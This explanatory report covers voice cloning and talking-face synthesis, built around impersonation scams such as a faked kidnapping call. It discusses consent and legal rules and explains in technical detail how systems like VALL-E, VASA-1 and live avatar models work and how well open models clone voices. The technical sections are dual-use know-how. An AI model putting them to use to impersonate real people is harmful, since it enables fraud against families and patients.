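# Impersonation by voice cloning and talking-face synthesis: detection, consent rules and the risk to people with cognitive impairment

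## What counts as impersonation by a synthetic voice or face

Impersonation means leading someone to believe that a particular real person is speaking or appearing when that person is not. A good mimic could always do this by telephone. Impersonators can now also use software that copies a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech or makes a photograph of that person appear to talk. The same software lets patients who have lost their speech talk in something close to their old voice, so using a synthetic voice is not always impersonation.

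*The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), a written statement to a United States Senate committee, describes a phone call that Deborah Del Mastro received in Martinez, California, at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May 2026. A man she did not know asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, and then Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter crying and saying sorry. The man said that the daughter had seen a drug deal, that a cartel was holding her, and that he wanted $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the phone for the next five and a half hours while she and her husband went from shop to shop, wiring a total of $5,400 in cash to Mexico. About four hours into the call, Del Mastro heard the voice again, sounding sad and saying that she loved her. The man eventually said he had released the daughter outside a Walmart. Nobody was there, so Del Mastro phoned her daughter and found that she was at work.

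That call met the four conditions for impersonation by synthetic voice. It had a real target, Sarah, whom her mother knew. The copy sounded enough like Sarah. The listener believed it was her: "I didn't question it at all," Del Mastro told Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*. And Sarah had given nobody permission to use her voice in this way. A call that fails any of these conditions is not impersonation by synthetic voice, though it might still do as much damage.

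Of the four, the copy has the least evidence behind it. Del Mastro insists in her statement that the voice was her daughter's and never mentions AI. Quigley reports the cloning as fact, while the headline of Leib (2026), *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, calls it only suspected. A mother who already feared for her child might also have mistaken a few seconds of a stranger's weeping for her daughter's. The same doubt applies to the earliest such call known to the lawyer Matthew Ferraro. Ferraro (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, dates it to February 2020, when a Pennsylvania attorney nearly wired $9,000 in bail money after hearing what he "believed" was a clone of his son's voice. Whether the voice was cloned hardly matters to the families, but it matters a good deal to anyone counting AI frauds and to any remedy that relies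 on detecting synthetic sound.

### The basic terms

A voice clone is a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person, and a reference sample is the recording or picture of that person used to make the copy. An impersonator can type words for text-to-speech software to turn into speech, or say them aloud and use voice conversion software to produce the same words in another person's voice. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, notes that the techniques have converged so much that some systems do both.

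A talking face, the visual counterpart of a voice clone, is synthetic video in which a particular person's face appears to say given words. A "replica" is any synthetic copy of an identifiable person's voice or face, whether or not the person agreed to it. A genuine recording, or "bona fide" recording in technical papers, is one of the person actually speaking.

### Neighbours of impersonation

Many synthetic voices do not copy a real person. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish text-to-speech system, has built-in voices designed to match no one. Invented speakers can still do harm. Ferraro describes AI-generated "doctors" who sell supplements on social media, and Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, describe anonymous callers who use synthetic voices to send police to schools, hospitals and private homes over bogus threats. The U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act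 of 2026* (2026), a bill that two senators introduced in March, would define "digital impersonation" to include imaginary individuals whom a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

That is a sensible choice for a fraud law, since the victim's money is gone either way. The narrower meaning is still worth keeping, because when no real person is imitated, nobody's consent is missing and the victim can't discover the deception as Del Mastro did, by ringing the real person back.

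A labelled parody copies a real person, usually without permission, but its audience knows it is a copy. The law may again draw the line elsewhere. The U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on rights in voice and likeness, exempts replicas in bona fide satire or parody, whether or not they are labelled. (It does withdraw the exemption for documentaries when a replica gives the false impression of an authentic recording.) A parody could therefore deceive someone and still escape liability under the bill. A labelled parody can also become an impersonation when it is reposted without the label.

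A licensed replica is not impersonation under the four-part test, because the person copied gave permission for that use. The permission does not extend to other uses, so an actor who licenses a voice for audiobooks has not agreed to a telephone call asking for money. Even when the use is licensed, a listener may mistake the clone for the living person on the line, and the listener has not agreed to that. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) distinguishes people who own a voice, who need ways to give, track and withdraw consent, from listeners, who need better means of detecting impersonation. The voice owner's permission does not protect the listener, which is one reason why disclosure rules exist alongside consent rules.

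A human mimic or someone using a hijacked account can create the false belief without a synthetic copy. Someone who writes to a man's friends from his stolen account to ask for a loan has copied neither his voice nor his face. People would ordinarily call this impersonation, and older law treats it as such. The California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010) makes it a crime to knowingly and credibly impersonate "another actual person" without consent, online or by other electronic means. An impersonation is credible if someone would reasonably believe it, or did. The statute includes three of the four parts but not the copy, so opening an e-mail account in another person's name can be enough. The fraud bill of 2026, by contrast, requires a visual or audio depiction made by technological means, so it does not cover an account that sends only text or, it seems, a gifted mimic.

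Both texts also require a bad purpose, which is not among the four parts of the definition. California requires an intent to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud, and the federal bill requires an intent to defraud. Hutiri and colleagues, who studied 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which speech-generating software led to harm, give a reason for leaving purpose out of the definition. They object to an earlier classification that treats impersonation as a type of fraud, because people also impersonate others to troll, sway an election or set groups against each other.

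### Hard cases

Sarah Ezekiel, an artist from north London, lost her speech to motor neurone disease at 34. For years she spoke through a machine with a robotic voice. AFP's *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years* (August 2025) reported that she was now using a clone of her own voice, which speaks the words she spells out by looking at letters on a screen. Although the sound is entirely synthetic, her listeners are right to believe that Ezekiel is speaking to them, because she chose the words and meant them.

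The case shows that impersonation depends on whose words are spoken, not on how the sound was produced. If someone else typed on her device without her knowledge, the same voice would count as an impersonation of her. A program that detects only whether sound is synthetic could not tell the two situations apart.

Ezekiel's voice clone is also only partly a copy of her voice. According to the BBC's *MND left her without a voice*, the assistive-technology company Smartbox asked for an hour of audio and received eight seconds from a VHS tape, with a television blaring over it. One program isolated her voice from the noise, but the result was thin and had an American lilt. A second program, trained on thousands of voices, then predicted the missing intonation. An old friend found the result realistic, but Ezekiel's children couldn't compare it with the original because they had no memory of her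 voice.

Conversely, footage can deceive without being synthetic. Amron (2026), a doctor who treats lipedema, a chronic disease that mostly affects women, told the Senate committee about an advertisement for a "miracle" cream that began circulating in the summer of 2025. Its makers had taken real footage of him from his YouTube channel and set it beside an AI-generated likeness and voice of his colleague Karen Herbst. Some of his own patients bought the cream. The synthetic version of Herbst is impersonation under any definition. The footage of Amron is harder to classify because viewers identified him correctly but were misled about what he was recommending.

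That is deception by context, which differs from playing an old voicemail over the phone as if it were a live call. The voicemail counts as impersonation in the wide sense, even though the recording is genuine, because the listener wrongly believes the person is speaking to them.

Voice anonymisation software alters a speaker's voice to hide who is talking, ideally by substituting a voice that resembles no known individual. Some systems instead pick a real person's voice from a database, which King calls impersonation rather than anonymisation. That seems too strong as a general rule, because nobody has mistaken the speaker for the voice's owner until a listener recognises the voice. But the risk is real, and it falls on the owner, who has no part in the conversation.

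Some misuse falls outside the definition. Hutiri and colleagues report that a viral social media channel synthesised the voices of dead children so that video clones of them could narrate their own murders. Presumably few viewers thought the children were speaking. The videos are wrong because of what they do to the dead and their families.

### The person copied, the person deceived and the maker of the tool

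Besides the impersonator, three parties have a stake in almost every case. The person copied may suffer without ever hearing the copy. Sarah was at work while a voice like hers pleaded with her mother. Amron's staff spent eleven days reporting versions of the advertisement as new ones replaced them, and he was most disturbed by the use of his name against his own patients. The person deceived loses money, acts on bad medical advice, or spends a day believing that a child is about to die.

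The maker of the tool decides how hard it is to copy someone without their consent. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a March 2025 assessment of six voice-cloning products by the American group Consumer Reports. Four of them let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, with a tick-box as the only check on consent. One of the four was ElevenLabs, whose software helped to restore Ezekiel's voice. Strict proof of consent would hinder fraudsters, but it could also hinder patients who can no longer read a sentence aloud. The makers of *Alania-2* require the speaker to read a text live for higher-grade clones but accept the user's word for instant clones, and they say openly that nothing else prevents misuse.

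In April 2026 Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reported that Senator Hassan was asking cloning companies whether they had moved beyond such self-attestation. The NO FAKES bill would not require them to. It would make the supplier of a tool liable only if the tool is primarily designed, or marketed, for unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or has little other commercial use, so a general-purpose cloning service would probably not be liable.

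The five witnesses at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine*, on 29 July 2026, included Amron, whose likeness had been used in a fraud, and Del Mastro, who had been deceived, but no maker of a cloning tool. Impersonation can also affect people other than the person imitated, the person deceived and the toolmaker. Hutiri and colleagues point out that when someone uses a synthetic voice to send armed police to a house, the residents may be physically harmed without having heard the voice, and the officers are both deceived and the ones who use force.

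### From repairing voices to copying them

The text-to-speech systems of the late 1990s joined together snippets of recorded speech. According to King, they needed a few tens of hours of recordings from a single speaker, usually a professional in a studio, and the finished system could reproduce only that speaker's voice. This was a heavy demand on patients who were about to lose their speech, because voice banking meant recording themselves before the illness took hold. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech* (2019) reports that a basic voice made from joined snippets required about 1,800 utterances, and an early neural-network voice required more than 5,000.

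Statistical models of speech reduced the amount of recording needed, because engineers could train a model on other people's speech and then adjust its settings towards a new speaker. This method, called voice adaptation, needed as little as seven minutes of healthy speech, but many patients no longer had healthy speech to record. Researchers developed voice reconstruction for these patients. *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice* (2025) describes one approach, which builds a model of the patient's impaired voice and another of an average voice with a similar accent and perceived gender, then replaces or blends the damaged parts of the first with the matching parts of the second. At first expert speech therapists had to choose the parts to repair, but later an automatic procedure chose them.

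The term "voice cloning" probably comes from this medical work. King tentatively traces it to a 2012 publication by Junichi Yamagishi and collaborators, including King, on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

Voice cloning went from needing minutes of recorded speech to needing seconds when neural systems began to take the reference sample as an input while generating speech, so they no longer had to be rebuilt for each new person. Arshad cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which a three-second clip yielded a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker, though that figure doesn't measure how often the clone would fool close relatives. The total amount of speech used to build a synthetic voice has meanwhile grown, but nearly all of it comes from people other than the one being copied. King reports that developers now train on 10,000 to 100,000 hours, gathered largely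 from online video, podcasts and audiobooks.

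## How a voice is cloned from a short recording

A cloning system uses the reference sample to determine what kind of voice to produce. For everything else, it relies on its training data, which includes recordings of thousands of other people. It can't assemble new sentences from the sample itself, because a few seconds of speech contain only a handful of words and lack many of the language's sounds.

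### What makes a voice recognisable

When someone speaks, the vocal folds open and close, roughly a hundred times a second in most men and two hundred in most women, and listeners hear that rate as pitch. The throat, mouth and nose then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. This gives the voice its timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people who say the same vowel at the same pitch. Accent depends on which sounds a speaker uses in which words, and rhythm depends on how long the sounds last and where the pauses fall. A spectrogram, which plots the energy of a sound across time and frequency, shows traces of pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm.

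Anatomy accounts for only part of how a person sounds. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between the "constraints" that the vocal tract imposes and the "choices" that a speaker makes within them. People can't change the length of their throats, but they speak differently to a baby than to a judge, and a cold changes how they sound too. A finger leaves much the same print each time, whereas a speaker produces the voice afresh. Voices do carry information about who is speaking, but Yang and colleagues argue that it doesn't follow that each person has a stable vocal pattern that nobody else shares, which is what the word "voiceprint" suggests.

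The term "voice print" comes from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where researchers invented the sound spectrograph and investigated during the Second World War whether it could identify speakers on enemy radio. Their 1944 report, which stayed classified until 1960, was cautious. It noted that microphones, emotion and disguise all change the pattern, and it proposed collecting figures on how common each vocal feature was, since a resemblance that many people share proves little. Lawrence Kersta dropped most of this caution in a 1962 article. He compared spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side, by eye, and reported 99.65% correct identifications. In his experiments, however, the right speaker was always among the candidates and the recordings dated from about the same time. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the method works when the speaker is a stranger who sounds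 similar to a candidate, or when recordings of the same person were made ten years apart. Forensic specialists have since rejected the method, but United States federal law still gives a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data.

Yang and colleagues argue that a program that separates speakers well on one set of recordings has shown only that it can do so on recordings of that kind. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on any two people having indistinguishable voices. If a voice has no fixed imprint, a clone only has to fall within the range over which the person's own voice varies, and that range is wide when the person is crying or on a bad line. If the weeping that Deborah Del Mastro heard did come from a clone of her daughter's voice, it was about the easiest kind of sound for a clone to imitate convincingly.

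### Preparing the text and the sample

Written text leaves much of its pronunciation unspecified. As King explains, the first stage of a text-to-speech system rewrites symbols and abbreviations as words, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety-nine". Many systems then convert the words into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. But phonemes don't fully determine how to say a sentence. A person might stress any of the three words in "I like apples", and a system that averages the three versions produces something no human would say. Current systems instead choose at random from the versions that their training has made likely. The result sounds more natural, but two runs on the same text can differ.

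Some systems prepare the reference sample by reducing it to a speaker vector, a list of numbers (typically a few hundred) whose length is the same however long the recording is. The network that computes the vector is trained on recordings of many people to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people.

Because of that training, nobody can rebuild a voice from the vector alone. The network learns to discard whatever doesn't help to tell speakers apart, including the words, the timing and most of the fine detail of the sound. Many different recordings therefore produce nearly the same vector, and no calculation can recover a particular recording from it. But a speech generator trained on thousands of speakers, with a vector for each, has learned which sounds tend to go with which vectors. Given a new vector, it produces a voice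 that could plausibly have had that vector.

This method has two weaknesses. The vector can capture recording conditions as well as the speaker's voice, as Yang and colleagues note, citing several studies. The generator may also poorly reproduce voices unlike those in its training data. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier systems that worked well from three seconds of speech if the speaker resembled those in the training data, but lost similarity and naturalness with other speakers. The paper's own system, VALL-E, built at Microsoft, keeps much more of the sample's detail. It turns the sample into a sequence of audio codes and continues that sequence as if it were the opening of an utterance.

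### Turning sound into codes

VALL-E takes its codes from EnCodec, a program that compresses audio for transmission and restores it at the other end. Raw audio is awkward for a language model because each second, at the quality VALL-E uses, consists of 24,000 measurements, any of which can take 65,536 values. EnCodec summarises every 320 measurements as one vector, which leaves 75 vectors, or frames, a second. It then uses residual vector quantisation to replace each vector with a few whole numbers.

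Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the number of the closest entry in a numbered list of typical vectors, called a codebook. A single codebook would have to be enormous to be accurate, so residual quantisation uses several small codebooks in turn, each encoding the error left by the one before.

This example uses ordinary numbers in place of vectors. Suppose the value to store is 7.4 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.4. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2. The entry closest to 2.4 is 2, which leaves 0.4. The third contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the entry closest to 0.4 is 0.5. The three chosen entries add up to 7.5, which reduces the error from 2.4 to 0.1.

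VALL-E represents each frame of audio as eight codes, one from each of eight codebooks with 1,024 entries. Together, the 8,192 entries can express about 10²⁴ combinations per frame. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a ten-second recording becomes a table of 750 rows, one per frame, and eight columns. A three-second sample has 225 rows, or 1,800 codes. Each code takes ten bits, so the sample takes 18,000 bits, one sixty-fourth of the size of the raw audio.

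The first codebook contributes most to the reconstructed speech and captures broad properties such as the speaker's identity, while the later ones add fine detail. Cloning requires codes that preserve both the words and the speaker's identity. A codec's codes keep both because the codec has to restore the original sound. Codes from HuBERT, a network that learns patterns in speech without transcripts, preserve the words but lose the speaker's identity.

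### Predicting the codes

VALL-E works like a language model for text, except that it predicts audio codes. It learns how probable a table of new codes is, given the text and the sample:

$$p(C \mid x, \tilde{C}; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_{t,1} \mid c_{<t,1}, \tilde{C}_{:,1}, x; \theta_{AR}) \; \prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_{:,j} \mid c_{:,<j}, \tilde{C}, x; \theta_{NAR})$$

Here *C* is the table of codes for the new speech, with one row for each of its *T* frames and one column for each of the eight codebooks. *C̃* is the table of codes for the sample, and *x* stands for the phonemes of the text. The vertical bar means "given", and the large Π means the terms after it are multiplied together. The code in row *t* of the first column is *c*ₜ,₁, and *c*₍<ₜ₎,₁ stands for the codes above it in that column. A colon in place of a row number means the whole column, so *c*:,ⱼ is column *j* and *c*:,<ⱼ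 is all the columns before it. The symbol *θ* stands for the internal settings that training adjusts in two separate networks, AR and NAR.

The AR (autoregressive) network fills in the first column one code at a time, and each code depends on those before it. This is slow, but it means the length of the utterance doesn't have to be fixed in advance, which is useful because people speak at different speeds. The NAR (non-autoregressive) network then fills in the other seven columns in order, each for all frames at once. Five seconds of new speech would take 375 steps for the first column but only seven more for the other 2,625 codes.

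The only term in the equation that carries the target's voice is *C̃*. To clone a voice, VALL-E receives the phonemes of the sample followed by those of the new text, and then continues the sample's codes. Wang and colleagues trained it on 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers, using transcripts from speech-recognition software, without giving the AR network an explicit imitation task. In such data, the voice, room and mood usually stay the same throughout a recording, and they found that the clones kept the echo and emotion of the sample. This helps anyone who wants a convincing copy, but it also means that the model doesn't separate the person from the circumstances of the recording.

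Predicting codes one after another can go wrong, so later researchers made VALL-E more stable by having the model also predict how the text lines up with the speech. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a successor that is stable without that step, and reports that it was the first such system to reach human parity on two standard collections of recordings. Both collections consist of people reading aloud, not talking to someone they know.

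### Turning noise into a spectrogram

Other systems use diffusion or flow models, which speech researchers borrowed from image generation. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to spectrograms of real speech, and the network learns to remove it. To generate speech, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text and the voice sample. A flow model learns which direction to move at each point between noise and speech, and can often produce speech in fewer steps. These systems generate the whole utterance at once, so they generally need to fix its length in advance.

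A decoder then produces the waveform, the sound itself. For audio codes, the codec's own decoder looks up the entries, adds them together and reverses the compression. A spectrogram needs a separate network because it usually lacks the exact timing of the sound waves.

Many recent systems combine the two approaches, using a language model to predict a coarse sequence of speech codes and a flow or diffusion model to add the acoustic detail. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 openly available voice-cloning models and found that these hybrids gave the most balanced results across languages. Design mattered more than size, as CosyVoice 2, a hybrid with 639 million adjustable settings, consistently did better than Higgs Audio, which has nearly six billion, in languages other than English.

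### Voice conversion and live calls

Voice conversion starts from speech, which already supplies the words and their timing. The system extracts a representation of what the speaker said, with as little information as possible about who said it. HuBERT's codes, which are a poor basis for copying a voice on their own, suit this purpose. The system then combines this representation with a speaker vector or a sample of the target's voice to generate new speech.

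The performer's pauses and emphasis can carry over into the converted voice, which helps a good actor, but the performer's accent may carry over too. King treats converting accent or speaking style as a variant of the usual task of changing the speaker's identity. A converted voice could therefore have the right timbre and still sound wrong to someone who knows how the target talks.

A live call limits how much delay a voice converter can add. Telephone engineers usually aim for no more than about 150 milliseconds in each direction and regard 400 as the outer limit. A converter that collects 100 milliseconds of speech, waits for another 50 for context and takes 50 to compute adds 200 milliseconds before any network delay. It must also generate each sound without the end of the sentence as context. Tests on finished recordings, where the software can use the whole sentence, therefore probably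 overstate the quality of live conversion.

On a live call, the computer also has to generate speech as fast as it is spoken. The real-time factor is the time a system takes to generate speech divided by the length of that speech. At a factor of 2, a minute of speech takes two minutes to generate. In English tests on a single data-centre graphics card, Jin and colleagues measured factors of about 2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS and 0.08 or less for OpenVoice, which generates speech in a stock voice and then converts its timbre. Both were slower in Chinese. OpenVoice was faster, but its clones resembled the target less closely. On one collection of audiobook readings, a speaker-verification program accepted 47% of them as the target, compared with 97% for Qwen3-TTS. These factors don't show which systems could sustain a live call, because all the measurements come from text-to-speech and some of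 the slower models have a streaming mode that starts playing before the sentence is complete.

### What current systems get wrong

Jin and colleagues tested how well voice cloning works outside clean, short recordings. They assembled 14,370 test items from 204 speakers and varied the sample, the text and the treatment of the finished audio across 18 conditions. They measured likeness by computing speaker vectors for the clone and the real person and scoring how closely the two pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. They measured accuracy by transcribing the clone with speech-recognition software and counting the wrong, missing and added words as a share of the text.

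If speaker vectors also reflect recording conditions, a clone that copies the echo of the room may get a higher likeness score. A clone can speak clearly without sounding much like the person it is meant to copy. With clean samples of people reading short English sentences, StyleTTS2 got only about 1% of words wrong but scored 0.24 for likeness, while Qwen3-TTS was as accurate and scored 0.62.

The hardest samples contained a second speaker, whose voice the researchers mixed in at four levels, from 10 decibels quieter than the target speaker to 5 decibels louder.

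| Model | Likeness, quiet second voice | Likeness, loud second voice | Word errors, quiet second voice | Word errors, loud second voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.60 | 0.24 | 10% | 239% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 6% | 66% |
| F5-TTS | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4% | 10% |
| ZipVoice | 0.59 | 0.37 | 3% | 16% |
| Fish Audio S2 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 4% | 4% |

The error rate can exceed 100% because the software may add words that are not in the text. Qwen3-TTS, among the best models on clean samples, failed almost completely when the second voice was louder. Fish Audio S2's speech stayed just as clear but sounded much less like the person being cloned. A system that simply continues the sample is likely to have this trouble, because nothing in the sample indicates which voice to continue.

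Ordinary background noise did less damage. The researchers used samples with ten kinds of noise, including a cafeteria, a car and a kitchen, each 10 decibels quieter than the speech. About half the models made hardly any more word errors than with clean samples, though many reproduced the voice less faithfully. Sarah Ezekiel's videotape clip, with its blaring television, was much harder to clone from.

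The text can cause failures too. Even the best models had word error rates of about 32% on passages full of dates, web addresses and stray symbols, although several of them made almost no errors on plain sentences. Some of the errors counted may not be real, because software can transcribe a correctly spoken web address in a way that looks wrong. Errors also rose in every model on texts that took minutes to read, but that test used only ten speakers.

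The test most relevant to fraud used scripts from recorded scam calls. An AI judge rated how well the emotion in the voice fitted the text on a scale from 0 to 3. Ordinary sentences scored close to 3, and the scam scripts scored between 1.2 and 2.2. Jin and colleagues conclude that cloning systems do not reliably express strong emotion. Their comparison can't quite support that, because the scam scripts ran for 20 to 40 seconds and most of the ordinary sentences for about three. Length alone might account for part of the gap. Recorded sales pitches are also a poor test of how well a cloned voice can imitate a sobbing relative.

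Most of these weaknesses would matter little to an impersonator, who needs only a few short, plain sentences and can often find a clean recording of the target online. A phone line may even help, because it removes any flaws in the clone that lie outside its frequency band. When the researchers simulated a phone line by removing everything below 300 and above 3,400 hertz, the clones lost more acoustic detail than under any other treatment, but a phone line removes the same frequencies from a genuine voice.

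Some researchers have tried to make recordings harder to clone by adding noise meant to be inaudible. In the benchmark, a method called SPEC cut the likeness of clones made by the model FishSpeech from 0.47 to 0.21. Slightly louder random noise cut it to 0.23. Recordings protected by SPEC scored only 1.4 on an automatic five-point scale of naturalness, about the same as those with random noise, and noise-removal software recovered only part of the lost quality. SPEC therefore seems to protect a voice largely by spoiling the recording, which would put off most people who want to post a video of themselves.

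### The leading systems and how much audio they need

Among the 18 open models, Qwen3-TTS had the best overall results on clean samples. Its voice likeness was the highest or tied for the highest in English, in Chinese and when the sample and the text were in different languages, and IndexTTS and CosyVoice 2 came close. Anyone can download these models, and some are small enough to run on a good home computer, so people can clone a voice without going through a company's permission checks.

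Jin and colleagues tested only open models, so they do not rank the commercial cloning services. They list text-to-speech products from OpenAI and Google, but neither offers the public a way to clone a voice. A high score on clean samples would also be a poor guide to how well a service performs on bad ones, as the results for Qwen3-TTS show.

VALL-E needed three seconds of audio in 2023, and current open models can also work from a few seconds. Likeness improved quickly as the sample grew to about 8 to 12 seconds, which is about the length of a typical voicemail greeting. It then levelled off for most models, though CosyVoice 2 and a few others kept improving.

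## How a photograph or video is made to speak

An impersonator needs only a cloned voice for a phone call, but a video call or an advertisement also requires a face. Software can supply that face in four ways, and people often call all four "deepfakes".

| Operation | Input | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip replacement | Existing video of the target, plus new speech | Identity, eyes, head movement, background | The mouth and the area around it |
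| Audio-driven portrait | One picture of the target, plus speech | The target's appearance | Everything that moves, which the software invents |
| Movement transfer | One picture of the target, plus video of another person | The target's appearance | The target's face takes on the other person's expressions and head movements |
| Face swapping | Pictures of the target, plus video of a performer, recorded or live | The performer's movements, body and surroundings | The performer's facial identity |

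Movement transfer and face swapping are easy to confuse because a human performer controls both. A transfer shows the hair, clothes and room in the target's photograph, while a swap shows the performer's own, so the performer in a swap must already look roughly like the target. When Firc, Drtil and colleagues staged live face swaps for *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), they matched performers to targets on gender and ethnic group because a mismatch on either most reliably breaks a swap. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fake videos for testing detectors, sorts video manipulation into three categories and treats portrait animation as a single category.

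The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) traces how the audio-driven systems developed. Wav2Lip edited only the mouth region. SadTalker predicted expressions and head positions for a 3D model of the face. Later diffusion systems, such as EMO and Hallo, generated the whole moving portrait from sound.

### One portrait system, step by step

VASA-1, a system from Microsoft researchers (Xu, Yang and colleagues, April 2024), is old by the standards of the field, but its parts are unusually easy to tell apart. It first splits a picture of a face into four components: a three-dimensional record of its appearance, a code for identity, a code for head position, and a code for facial movement, which covers lips, expression, gaze and blinking. To animate the picture, the system keeps the appearance and identity and replaces the head position and facial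 movement.

The split has to be clean, or the target's face will look like somebody else's as it moves. The researchers take two frames, A and B, from the same video, and put A's head position on B and B's facial movement on A. Both results should be the same picture, with A's head position and B's expression, so training penalises any difference between them. Training also penalises movements from one person that alter the identity of another. This second penalty raised the similarity between the animated face and the original from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, so the movements still altered the identity somewhat.

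Next, a speech network called Wav2Vec2 turns the audio into a list of numbers for each video frame. These numbers describe the sound, not the words. VASA-1 could animate faces to singing and non-English speech without training on either.

A diffusion model then generates the movement. It works like the ones used in voice cloning, except that the noise turns into a sequence of head positions and facial movements instead of a spectrogram. Training minimises the average of

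$$\lVert X^0 - H(X^t, t, C) \rVert^2$$

where *X*⁰ is the movement in a real video, *Xᵗ* is the same movement with an amount *t* of noise added, and *C* stands for the conditions, chiefly the audio. *H* is the network, which tries to recover the original. The system works through the speech in short windows and includes the end of the previous window among the conditions, so that the head doesn't jump where two windows meet.

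Finally, a decoder bends the stored appearance into each new position and draws the frame. Every frame starts from the same appearance and identity code, which keeps the face stable.

Lip timing gets extra help from a technique called guidance. The network predicts the movement twice, with the audio and without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{X} = (1+\lambda)\,H(\text{with audio}) - \lambda\,H(\text{without audio})$$

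VASA-1 sets *λ* to 0.5. If the network predicts that the mouth will open 10 millimetres with the audio and 6 without it, the result is 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6, or 12 millimetres.

This explains why VASA-1 scored higher than real videos on lip timing. Researchers usually measure lip timing with SyncNet, a network that scores how well mouth movements fit a sound. On one-minute clips, VASA-1 scored 7.96 and real videos scored 7.19. Without audio guidance, VASA-1 scored 7.13. A score above a real person's probably means that the lips follow the sound more closely than human lips do. It doesn't mean that the face looks more real. The generated heads moved only 60 to 80% as much as real ones.

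### What had to change for live video

VASA-1 is fast because its diffusion model handles only a compact description of movement. Many newer systems apply diffusion to the picture itself, which can include hands, hair and clothing but requires far more computation. *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from such a model, with 14 billion adjustable settings. On one H100, a data-centre graphics card, that original model produced 0.29 frames a second, and the first frame took 45.5 seconds. It also generated all the frames of a clip together, so early frames depended on later ones, which can't work on a call because the later speech doesn't exist yet.

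Huang and colleagues retrained the model to generate video in short blocks that depend only on earlier blocks. They also distilled it, training a copy to reach a similar result in four steps, far fewer than the original needs. That raised the speed to 3.7 frames a second. They then divided the work among five cards, like an assembly line. Four of the cards each perform the same noise-removal step on every block and pass it on, and the fifth turns finished blocks into pictures. With further optimisation, the system reached 45 frames a second and showed its first frame after 1.21 seconds.

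When a video is generated in blocks, flaws carry over from each block to the next and the face slowly drifts. To counter this, the system deliberately keeps its record of earlier blocks noisy. The noise hides fine detail, including accumulated errors, but leaves the broad movement visible. The model takes the person's appearance from one fixed reference frame instead. In videos longer than five minutes, similarity to the reference picture was 0.97 with this method and 0.81 without it. The method assumes that the background hardly changes, which is true of most video calls.

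The other way to produce live video is to keep the movement generator small. According to *Decoupled Self-Forcing Distillation for Streaming Talking Head Generation* (2026), the large distilled models often need several graphics cards, while the small ones rely on renderers that limit expression or reproduce fine detail poorly.

In *AVTR-1*, Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) describe each frame's movement with only 42 numbers and generate five frames, or 200 milliseconds of video, at a time. The system's speech network was built for whole recordings, so they retrained it to give similar output from about half a second of sound. This cut the error caused by the short window from roughly 50% to 12%. The system also uses the other person's audio, so the face can react while that person speaks.

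| System | Source | Frames per second | Delay | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-1 | Xu and colleagues | 40 | 0.17 s before the video starts | One RTX 4090 (consumer card) |
| Live Avatar | Huang and colleagues | 45 | 1.21 s to first frame, about 3 s end to end | Five H100s |
| SoulX-LiveAct | *SoulX-LiveAct* (2026) | 20 | 0.94 s | Two H100s or H200s |
| AVTR-1 | Kravtsov and colleagues | 25 | 0.04 s to first frame, about 1.8 s end to end | One L40S (data-centre card) |

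The delay figures measure different things. AVTR-1's longer figure includes the time an automated agent takes to understand a question and compose a spoken reply. Papers can also give outdated figures for rival systems. *SoulX-LiveAct* reports 20 frames a second and a delay of 2.89 seconds for Live Avatar, which match the figures Huang and colleagues list for a version without their last optimisations.

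Some systems are much faster. *LeapTalk* (2026) reports up to 200 frames a second on a single graphics card, though a video call needs only about 25. *AvatarForcing* (2026) notes that a system may still lag because it has to wait for future audio before it can draw the present frame. A system that needs ten frames of look-ahead at 25 frames a second will lag by at least 0.4 seconds on any hardware.

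Faster generation can also make lip-sync less accurate. In *SoulX-FlashHead* (2026), the light version ran at 96 frames a second with a SyncNet score of 4.70, while the high-quality version ran at 10.8 frames a second and scored 5.53. Live Avatar scored 7.03 on short clips and AVTR-1 scored 3.28, but these scores come from different test videos and aren't directly comparable. Ditto, for example, scored 3.98 on Huang and colleagues' long videos and 3.11 on Kravtsov and colleagues' conversations, where AVTR-1 ranked second of seven systems.

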